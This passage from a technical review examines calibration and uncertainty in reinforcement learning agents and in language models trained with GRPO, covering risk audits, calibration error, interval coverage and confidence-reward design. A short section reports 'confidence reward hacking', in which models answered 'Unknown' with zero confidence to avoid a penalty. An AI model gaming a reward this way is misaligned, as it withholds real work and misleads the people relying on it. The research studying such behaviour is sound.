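Prasad also compared two ways of choosing the safer action in top-ranked states where the two actions' true worst outcomes clearly differed. One was to take the action with the better predicted average over the worst tenth of returns, and the other the action with the higher predicted mean return. The table shows how often each method identified the safer action.

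| | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, worst tenth | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| QR-DQN, mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51, worst tenth | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| C51, mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |

QR-DQN's risk predictions were useful in Breakout but worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN's were also useful in Breakout, where they were right 79 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for the mean. In Asterix, they were right only 47 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the mean. Each figure for QR-DQN and C51 is based on only 14 to 35 states, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Prasad found nothing in the agents' outputs that a user could use to determine whether the risk predictions are useful in a given case.

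The good result in Breakout is compatible with the low correlation there. An action's worst outcomes depend on both the average and the shape of its distribution, so an agent may rank the two actions correctly even if the size of the trade-offs it predicts is meaningless.

### Why recalibration and ensembling fell short

If an agent's predictions were only too large, one could shrink them. Prasad fitted the best rule for converting predicted trade-offs into measured ones without reversing the order of any two predictions, then applied it to new states. On RiskyGrid, the corrected predictions included 98 to 99 per cent of the real trade-offs, and the audit refuted none.

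Such a rule can stretch or shrink predictions but can't reorder them. Suppose the predictions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the measured values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, halving every prediction fixes them. If the measured values are 0.02, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.01, the best rule gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, which are too small to act on. Similarly, on MinAtar, the only correction that reduced refutations shrank the top predictions to between 12 and 22 per cent of their size. The corrected predictions passed the audit because they no longer predicted any risk, and none of the real trade-offs survived the correction.

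Ensembling looked more promising, because agents with different seeds predicted mostly different trade-offs. For a typical top prediction, the other seeds reproduced only 3.8 per cent of its size. Prasad trained five QR-DQN networks on a shared replay memory and averaged their quantiles:

| Top predictions refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95% | 100% | 95% |
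| Average of five | 81% | 98% | 57% |

Averaging also produced the first eight confirmed predictions, all in Breakout. But correlations with the truth stayed between −0.11 and 0.14, so averaging removed some false risks without making the remaining predictions informative. Training QR-DQN to maximise its worst outcomes did not help, and 88 to 98 per cent of its top predictions were refuted.

More training didn't help either. The false risks appeared within 500,000 steps of Breakout and were still there at 3 million, though the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across the 33 runs, agents that scored higher did not make better predictions. Prasad suspects the cause is that all three methods learn distributions from their own estimates while the policy keeps changing. The same kind of network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly, which suggests the problem lies in the training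 process rather than the architecture. But the agent on RiskyGrid also learned from its own estimates and did well, so that alone does not explain the failure.

### How far the result reaches

The audit is a single author's preprint, and most of its evidence comes from three small games. Prasad also tested ready-made QR-DQN agents on two full Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, because most of the Seaquest predictions were too small to tell from noise. Those agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so their predicted spread could not have come from that randomness. An Atari agent trained with randomly repeated actions would be a fairer test.

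The audit also provides little evidence about unfamiliar states, because all its states came from the agents' own play and it tested predicted differences in risk between actions. If an ensemble's members disagree more on a new level, their disagreement could still be a good warning that its states are unfamiliar, even if every trade-off the ensemble predicted were false.

Prasad names two kinds of method that may behave differently, a calibrated evidential method from Stutts and colleagues (2024) and a conformal method from Gan and colleagues (2025). Conformal methods use past prediction errors to set the width of an interval so that it contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. That rate is normally an average over many cases, so the intervals could meet it and still be too narrow in the few states where a cautious agent would change its action. Conformal methods would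 therefore need the same state-by-state check.

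## What would calibrated confidence mean for an agent, and how is it measured?

Calibration applies only to a probability for something that can turn out true or false. An agent could usefully give such a probability for three things:

| Forecast | Calibrated if | Needed for the check |
|---|---|---|
| This attempt will succeed: 80% | 80% of attempts with this forecast succeed | Finished attempts |
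| The return will be between 3 and 6: 90% | 90% of such intervals contain the return that follows | Finished attempts |
| Moving left is the best action: 80% | Left is best in 80% of states with this forecast | The value of every action, including those the agent avoids |

Researchers can check an agent's forecasts of success and return by observing ordinary play. To check whether an action was best, they have to make the agent try the alternatives from the same state many times, as Prasad did in the audit of predicted risks. Most researchers therefore measure the probability of success. *VLAConf* (2026), which concerns robots that follow written instructions, defines this as the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed under the robot's current policy, given the instruction and everything observed so far.

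### Why an action probability is not a forecast

The Breakout agent moves left with probability 0.97, but this number doesn't predict how often moving left succeeds. The policy-gradient update never compares the two, so they can differ by any amount unless training adds such a comparison.

Paul (2026) reports an extreme case in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*. A small learning program chose how to set up a frozen language model for each tool-use task, including the prompt style, memory use and number of steps allowed. The six settings gave 729 possible configurations. Paul tested two learners: an ε-greedy bandit that estimated the value of each configuration, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Each learner ran for 60 episodes on each of two seeds, for 240 episodes in all.

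Paul took the softmax probability of the chosen configuration as the learner's confidence. It averaged 0.0014 for both learners, although the bandit succeeded in 64 per cent of its episodes and REINFORCE in 58 per cent. Sixty episodes were too few to separate the scores of the 729 configurations, so each kept a probability of roughly 1/729, or 0.0014. With four configurations and equal scores, the confidence would have been 0.25, even though the tasks would have been no easier. A rule that called a human whenever confidence fell below 0.5 would have done so in nearly every episode.

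The error can also go the other way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probability of the move it named was close to 1, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the move. They considered this probability a poor proxy for uncertainty, so they instead counted how often the model chose each move over repeated attempts.

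### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the attempts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, conf(b), with the share of its attempts that succeeded, acc(b):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an agent gives 50 attempts a confidence of 0.9, and 35 succeed, then gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 33 succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0.06, so the ECE is 0.13. Paul's learners had an ECE of 0.607, almost exactly their overall success rate minus 0.0014.

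ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it can improve simply because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always reports 0.95 confidence has an ECE of 0.35 if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If its success rate rises to 90 per cent, its ECE drops to 0.05, though the agent is no better at recognising its own failures. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect and adds a version of ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Paul's learners would score about zero on that version, since they were never noticeably overconfident.

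Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose an agent gives every move a confidence of 0.8, and its moves to the left always succeed while an equal number to the right succeed 60 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 80 per cent, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) computes the error separately for each action, which would show a gap of 0.2 for both left and right moves.

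### Interval coverage

For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share that contain the true outcome. Intervals with a nominal level of 90 per cent should contain it 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose an agent gives a 90 per cent interval for its return at the start of each of 400 episodes, half on familiar levels and half on shifted ones. The first row of the table shows the results. The other rows show the results expected after two corrections, if returns are normally distributed around the agent's predictions.

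| | Familiar | Shifted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | 178 of 200 (89%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 262 of 400 (65.5%) |
| Every interval 2.3 times as wide | 200 of 200 (100%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Familiar 1.03 times, shifted 3 times as wide | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

Widening every interval by the same factor corrects the average coverage but leaves the intervals needlessly wide on familiar levels and still too narrow on shifted ones. If the agent gave both kinds of level similar widths before, it still does, so an operator cannot tell from the widths which levels are unfamiliar. The result also depends on the mix of episodes, since coverage would fall to 80 per cent if the agent met only shifted levels. The correction in the last row avoids both problems but requires knowing which levels have shifted, which is what the operator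 wanted to learn from the intervals.

Training for coverage does not necessarily help. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a DQN variant with a loss that balances coverage against interval width, with a coverage target of 90 per cent for one of its two distributions. The target is for marginal coverage, the average over all cases, so the second row of the table would satisfy it.

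Conditional coverage is the stronger requirement that intervals contain the true value at the stated rate for each kind of input. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves that, for models that predict how highly people will rate an answer, its intervals approach conditional coverage as the calibration data grow. The proof assumes that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution and that the model's quantiles converge to the true ones. The first assumption fails when test levels are drawn from a different distribution than the calibration data, and the second assumes much of what one would want to check.

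### Calibrated and informative forecasts

A forecast is informative if it differs between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts. The first always forecasts 0.6. The second forecasts 0.9 for half of its attempts and 0.3 for the rest, and succeeds at those rates. The third tells the same two groups apart but forecasts half the correct probability for each, 0.45 and 0.15.

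| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 or 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

AUC here is the chance that a successful attempt had a higher forecast than a failed one, with ties counting half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. It penalises both miscalibrated forecasts and forecasts that do little to distinguish successes from failures.

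The agent that always forecasts 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to intervene. Doubling the third agent's forecasts would make them as good as the second's, but no such correction can help the first, because it gives every attempt the same forecast. Likewise, replacing the 0.0014 in Paul's experiment with a constant 0.61 would bring the ECE close to zero without identifying any failures. Paul suggests rescaling the softmax or using the gap between the two best values, but did not test either.

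Work on robots shows how much the two properties can differ in practice. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot policies that output each action as several tokens, for example one per direction of movement. They averaged the probabilities of the selected tokens and tested the average as a forecast of success. The two could plausibly be linked, because a policy tends to give its chosen action a high probability in familiar states, where it is also more likely to succeed. Zollo and Zemel measured the forecast's error instead of assuming that this link holds.

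Zollo and Zemel found that confidence was systematically too high for some parts of the action and too low for others. The standard correction, Platt scaling, fits a curve 1/(1 + e^(−(αc + β))) that converts a confidence c into a success probability. When α is positive, this preserves the order of the forecasts. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each part of the action and average the results, which can change the order as well as the level. They also averaged confidence across several rewordings of the instruction, which consistently reduced calibration error in their simulated tasks.

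Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, concentrated on the order. The robot policy OpenVLA attempted ten simulated tasks from 50 starting positions each. At first its action confidence was no better than guessing at separating failures from successes, with an AUC of 0.45. Godwin then trained the policy on pairs of moments, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task, with the loss

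[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the confidences in the successful and the failed attempt. The loss is zero once c⁺ leads by 0.2. On 100 held-out configurations the AUC rose to 0.74, or to 0.73 with the same summary of confidence as before training.

This training makes confidence more informative but does nothing to calibrate it, because confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 give zero loss, and so do 0.3 and 0.1. Godwin draws the same distinction and does not test calibration. The training also changed the robot's behaviour, and average success fell from 58 to 55 per cent. A much simpler alternative left the policy unchanged and trained a linear function of its internal features to predict failure. It reached an AUC of 0.64, and the test set was too small to show that retraining the policy was better.

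### What reinforcement learning adds to the problem

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour, so its predictions go out of date whenever its policy changes. In the state where moving left brings 1 and moving right brings 2, an agent that nearly always moves left can correctly predict a return of about 1. Once it learns to move right, that prediction is only about half the actual return, even though the environment has not changed.

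Predicting the return of one policy from data gathered by another is especially hard. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) checks the coverage of intervals for what would happen under a target policy. Coverage departed most from the nominal level, in both directions, on tasks where few recorded trajectories followed that policy. Such tasks were more common at longer forecast horizons.

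Bootstrapping causes a second difficulty, because the target used to correct a forecast contains the agent's own estimates. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a check on learned values that allows for this. Among states with the same estimated value, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state should on average equal that value. Applying a correction to an already trained Q-network for the robot Hopper reduced this calibration error but left the squared error of individual state-action estimates against their targets about the same.

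A small discrepancy in this check can mean a large error in the forecast. For the Q-learning agent whose estimates were all 15 too high, the discrepancy would be only 0.15 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying it by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, gives the true error. Comparing the forecasts with complete returns would measure that error directly, but it requires finished episodes under the current policy.

A calibrated probability of success is also not a calibrated estimate of return. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion* describes a method that decides when a reasoning system should use more computation on a problem, and notes that the error in its success probability does not account for the amount of later computation. Similarly, a robot might have a 90 per cent chance of success on either of two routes, even if one takes ten times as long.

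Finally, an agent's forecasts can be checked only for the actions it chooses. Suppose it gives moving left a 90 per cent chance of success and moving right 30 per cent, and therefore always moves left. If 90 per cent of its attempts succeed, it looks perfectly calibrated, even if moving right would have succeeded every time.

### Calibrated models of the environment

An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by forecasting the next state instead of the return. It observes the next state one step later, so the target contains no estimates. The environment's response to an action also does not depend on the policy. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to model-based agents, which learn to predict the environment and plan with those predictions.

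Their agent holds out some of its experience, trains its model on the rest, and uses the held-out part to measure how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. Suppose a shop's model puts the 90th percentile of tomorrow's demand at 120 units, but on held-out days demand fell below the model's 90th percentile only 70 per cent of the time. The corrected model treats 120 as the 70th percentile and puts the 90th higher, so the planner plans for higher demand.

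Malik and colleagues tested the method on the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The agent lost a point for every unit that spoiled and every unit of demand it couldn't meet.

| | Units spoiled | Demand not met | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Calibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Stock at 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

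They report a 14 per cent improvement from calibration, although these totals imply 18 per cent. The gain came from ordering more, which more than doubled spoilage but cut shortages by almost half.

They also calibrated a bandit algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. On a census dataset, calibration raised its total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Calibration made no significant difference on artificial data that fitted the algorithm's assumptions, where its uncertainty estimates should already have been accurate. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a calibrated model came close to the best known return after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

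Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness, meaning forecasts close to 0 or 1. They prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, but that value is an average. Suppose an agent moves left and right equally often, winning whenever it moves left and losing whenever it moves right. A model that predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for both actions is calibrated and gives the correct average return, but it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a model that predicts the same average probability for everything would be useless, and that an uncalibrated model can still work if it ranks the actions correctly. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that correcting the uncertainty of already informative models usually improves decisions.

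### When low entropy is a real mistake

An agent with well-founded uncertainty still has to decide how to act on it. Charpentier and colleagues point out that incomplete knowledge can make a random policy the best one, and *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) covers this point more fully.

An agent that has trained on a limited set of levels cannot know exactly how the environment behaves elsewhere. Many possible environments fit its experience and differ only on levels it has not seen. Ghosh and his colleagues describe the agent's situation as a game in which each episode takes place in one of these environments, drawn according to how probable each is given the training data. The game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because the agent is not told which environment it is in, even when it sees the whole screen. They call it the epistemic POMDP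 and show that an agent generalises as well as its evidence allows if and only if it maximises its expected return in this game.

In one of Ghosh's examples, an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, receiving a penalty for each wrong guess. Every picture has one correct label, so in any single environment the best policy always gives that label and has zero entropy. Suppose a new picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.7 and a coat with probability 0.3, and the agent may guess up to 20 times.

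| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess T-shirt | 6.0 |
| Guess T-shirt 70% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess T-shirt 60% of the time | 0.92 |
| Guess T-shirt first, then coat | 0.3 |

Standard training produces the policy that always guesses T-shirt, which fails on every guess if the picture is a coat. Among policies without memory, the best guesses T-shirt about 60 per cent of the time and has an entropy of 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its probability of guessing T-shirt still differs from the agent's degree of belief that the picture is a T-shirt, which is 0.7. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses does better still and needs no randomness.

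Ghosh's second example is a maze that the agent sees from above. If a trained agent wrongly tries to walk into a wall, the picture stays the same, so a deterministic policy without memory tries the same move again and never gets out. A policy that chose another move 5 per cent of the time would take about 20 steps on average to try one.

Low entropy is therefore a mistake when the environments that fit the evidence have different best actions, the agent can try again after an error, and its policy does not depend on what has just happened. If the agent had only one guess at the picture, always choosing T-shirt would be right 70 per cent of the time, while the 60 per cent policy would be right only 54 per cent of the time. Randomness would also be pointless if every plausible environment had the same best action.

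Finding the best policy exactly requires the probability of every environment that fits the data, which is infeasible to compute in most interesting problems. Ghosh and his colleagues approximated the best policy with LEEP, an algorithm based on the statistical bootstrap. LEEP performed better than PPO on unseen levels of four Procgen games, whose levels are randomly generated. Ghosh calls LEEP a crude approximation, and because it was compared only with PPO, the results don't show how much of the gain came from better handling of uncertainty.

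*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) makes the randomness depend on uncertainty more directly. It trains an ensemble of agents to earn reward and a separate policy with memory to explore as widely as possible. On a new level, disagreement within the ensemble is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. When that uncertainty is high, the exploring policy takes over to try to reach a state where the ensemble agrees on an action. Unlike an entropy bonus, this method does not push the agent to act randomly where the ensemble already agrees. However, if all the members make the same mistake, the exploring policy will not take over.

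## Does reinforcement learning make language models overconfident in the same way?

Developers now train language models with PPO and its relative GRPO, which makes them policy-gradient agents whose actions are tokens. The reward often records only whether the final answer is right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward m from an answer's reward r, and it also divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

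A = (r − m)/σ

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that express doubt or certainty.

A language model's confidence can mean its token probabilities or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The written number is a forecast that can be checked. Token probabilities describe how concentrated the policy is, and they apply to a particular wording rather than to the answer. If a model always answers 42 but has a thousand equally likely ways of deriving it, each text has a probability of 0.001.

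### Why a right-or-wrong reward permits certainty

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that overconfidence follows from the training objective. Without an entropy term, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of all correct texts:

J = Σ π(y), summed over the correct texts y

A model that puts probability 1 on a single correct text gets J = 1, the highest possible value. The paper treats this collapse onto one text as the outcome of training, but its proof shows that any distribution over only correct texts also gives J = 1, so maximizing J doesn't require the collapse.

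Whether training reaches that point depends on the update rule. Suppose a model can write texts A and B, which are right, or C, which is wrong. A and B have the same advantage, so the natural gradient raises their scores equally and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The plain gradient also multiplies each advantage by the text's probability, which favours A if it is already more likely than B. The table shows the end result of small, exact updates.

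| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Natural gradient, once C reaches 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Plain gradient, once C reaches 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The plain gradient keeps favouring A, but more and more slowly, because the advantages of A and B shrink as C becomes less likely. Learning from samples can narrow the policy further, since training reinforces only the correct texts that the model happens to write.

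For *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO and measured how often each solved a problem in one try and in at least one of 32 tries. Their results can be used to check how far real training goes. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

| | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 32 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 32 tries |
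|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.0 → 73.4 | 93.5 → 91.3 | 6.3 → 10.5 | 26.7 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.2 → 69.4 | 90.6 → 88.6 | 5.1 → 9.7 | 19.6 → 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1 → 52.9 | 84.8 → 79.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 10.8 → 7.0 |

On MATH-500, all three models improved with one try but solved fewer problems with 32 tries. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, both Qwen models improved on both measures. None of the models ended up always giving the same answer to a problem. A model that did would score the same with one try as with 32, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 18 points higher with 32 tries on MATH-500. It must therefore have given both right and wrong answers to at least 18 per cent of the problems.

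Xu and colleagues also found that many wrong answers became more probable than in the starting model, even though training penalises wrong answers. Presumably these answers share steps with correct ones and become more probable when training reinforces those steps. The researchers call a wrong answer an overconfident error if its probability has risen, even from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so the term doesn't refer to calibration.

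Their remedy multiplies the penalty for a wrong answer by 1 + ln(1 + e^c), where c is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, averaged over its tokens. It raised the 32-try score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 91.3 to 94.3 per cent. But the factor is 1.69 even when c is zero, so the method also increases the penalty for wrong answers that have not become more probable. A version that increased the penalty only when c was positive reached 93.1 per cent.

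### From training questions to new ones

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also argues that certainty spreads to new questions. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on one question should stay nearly certain on very similar inputs, even when a small change makes its answer wrong. But continuity guarantees this only within some range of inputs, which may be too small to include another real question, and the paper does not measure that range. Accuracy on unseen problems also rises during training, so the model's skill transfers to new questions along with its certainty.

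A simpler reason to expect high token probabilities on new questions is that a model that gets one try does best by always giving the most likely answer, as when guessing once whether a picture shows a T-shirt or a coat. If that answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the best policy gives it with probability 1 and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Like the Breakout agent's 0.97, this probability is overconfident only if someone treats it as a forecast of success.

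### How calibration changes during training

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over about 120 steps of GRPO. The paper defines this confidence as the product of an answer's token probabilities, but a 500-token answer would then need an average probability of 0.99996 per token to reach 0.98, so the figures are probably adjusted for length. The table shows overall results on five sets of mathematics problems.

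| | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token confidence, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, as it can when accuracy rises. The paper still concludes that training worsened calibration, because a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence. Something must be wrong with these figures, since this measure adds up only some of the gaps included in ECE and so cannot exceed the ECE of 0.248. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The lower AUC is better evidence of harm, because after training the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

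*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in smaller models. The models answered questions about text passages and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had removed two of the ten passages for each question, sometimes including those with the answer. The table compares the models before reinforcement learning, after training with a right-or-wrong reward, and after training with an added Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence.

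| Model | Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Before | 28% | 81% | 0.65 |
| | Right or wrong | 42% | 97% | 0.53 |
| | With Brier penalty | 42% | 48% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | Before | 31% | 75% | 0.76 |
| | Right or wrong | 44% | 81% | 0.74 |
| | With Brier penalty | 42% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 (E2B) | Before | 30% | 76% | 0.74 |
| | Right or wrong | 40% | 98% | 0.52 |
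| | With Brier penalty | 42% | 36% | 0.73 |

All three models were badly overconfident before reinforcement learning began. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised their accuracy and their stated confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 12 points in Gemma, hardly changed in Qwen 2.5 and shrank in Qwen 3.

The rise in stated confidence is odd because the reward did not depend on it. The model writes the number after giving its answer, so the updates to the number should cancel out on average. Individual updates still reinforce whatever number accompanied a right answer, and the reward does not correct inaccurate numbers. The model may therefore drift towards a number that it already writes often, much as sampled updates can commit a bandit agent to one arm. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

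### Rewarding accurate statements

Suppose an answer is right 60 per cent of the time. A right-or-wrong reward averages 0.6 whether the model claims 60 or 100 per cent confidence. A penalty equal to the Brier score makes the difference matter:

Claiming 100%: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

Claiming 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

No other claim costs less than 0.24, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success.

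In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. They proved that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration, and reported that it improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

The point for a right answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can answer "unknown" with zero confidence, be reliably wrong and pay nothing, which beats an honest attempt that costs 0.24. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. If a model succeeds with probability p and states p honestly, its average reward is:

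Brier penalty alone: −p(1 − p)

Correctness minus the Brier penalty: p − p(1 − p) = p²

Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty: p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

The second formula rises steadily with p, so the model always gains by trying to answer correctly. The third is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Tan and colleagues derived a general test for rewards that make honest claims optimal. Such a reward never makes giving up the better choice if, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

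The results for Qwen 2.5 on the questions with missing passages closely follow the theory:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 |

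The model with the lowest calibration error never answers correctly. Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones. In one batch of training data, it answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

A reward can pass the test and still lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward that passes but punishes overclaiming more than underclaiming. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 scored 26 per cent when trained with this reward and 42 per cent when trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The researchers suggest that the model learned to favour unsure answers, which were less often right, and so had fewer correct examples to learn from.

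### When stated confidence gets stuck

Training can also fail to teach a model to report its confidence accurately. In some runs with Qwen 2.5, average stated confidence settled near 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. The model would often write that a passage directly supported its answer and then give a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model was treating the scale as 0 to 10, and that the reward reinforced the mistake.

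The Brier penalty shows how this could happen. At the starting accuracy of 28 per cent, the average penalty is 0.23 for a claim of 10 per cent and 0.48 for the model's usual claim of about 81 per cent. Once accuracy reaches 42 per cent, the penalty is 0.35 for a claim of 10 per cent and would be 0.24 for a claim of 42 per cent. But a model that always writes 10 never tries 42, so it cannot learn that 42 is better. This is premature convergence, where the actions are the confidence figures the model writes. It doesn't explain why the same thing happened in a run with a right-or-wrong reward, where the claim didn't affect the reward.

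The problem mostly disappeared when Tan and colleagues repeated the runs, and they used the repeats for their main results. The results above therefore show what these rewards can achieve but probably overstate how reliably they do so.

### Training the answer and the claim separately

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Damani and colleagues' reward reduces accuracy. A model trained with it scored 56.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the GRPO model scored only 57.4 per cent when it was also prompted to state its confidence, so most of the difference may come from the prompt.

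The paper attributes the loss to a conflict between the accuracy and calibration gradients. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 90 per cent confidence when right and 70 per cent when wrong. Its average confidence of 80 per cent is 30 points too high. Reinforcing right answers makes the model state 90 per cent confidence more often, while better calibration seems to require lower stated confidence. However, the proof of the conflict holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient. If accuracy in this example rises to 60 per cent, average confidence rises only to 82 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.

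A combined reward can still interfere with learning. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the one with the lowest stated confidence scores highest, so training also reinforces its faulty reasoning.

The paper's remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), avoids this by computing separate advantages for the answer tokens and the confidence tokens. The answer gets a binary reward for correctness. The confidence statement's reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the group's accuracy and that answer's outcome. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

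DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3 per cent and ECE 0.258, which supports keeping the two apart.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward doesn't always favour honest claims. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to a question are right, it cannot tell which, and the confidence targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Claiming 0.8 every time brings an average penalty of 0.20, while claiming the honest 0.6 brings one of 0.24. The reward therefore doesn't guarantee the good calibration that DCPO showed in these tests.

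### An older cause of confident wording

Before right-or-wrong rewards became common, developers mainly used PPO with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that such reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. These reward models therefore encouraged overclaiming, whereas a right-or-wrong reward only fails to discourage it. The researchers reduced the calibration error by including stated confidence in the reward model's training data. Their experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so the size of the bias may differ in current reward models.

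### How language models differ from game-playing agents

A Breakout agent starts with nearly equal action probabilities, so any later concentration comes from its training, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong preferences learned from text. The models that Tan and colleagues tested overstated their accuracy by 43 to 53 points before reinforcement learning, so measuring overconfidence only afterwards would attribute too much of it to reinforcement learning. Pretraining also reduces the need for exploration. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 93.5 per cent of MATH-500 problems within 32 tries each, so it mainly had to learn to produce correct answers more often.

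The errors of Q-learning have no close counterpart in reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO keeps no value estimates for individual tokens, so it never takes a maximum over noisy estimates, and its rewards come from a checker instead of its own predictions. PPO has a critic, but the critic estimates one value for the text so far, not one for every possible next token.

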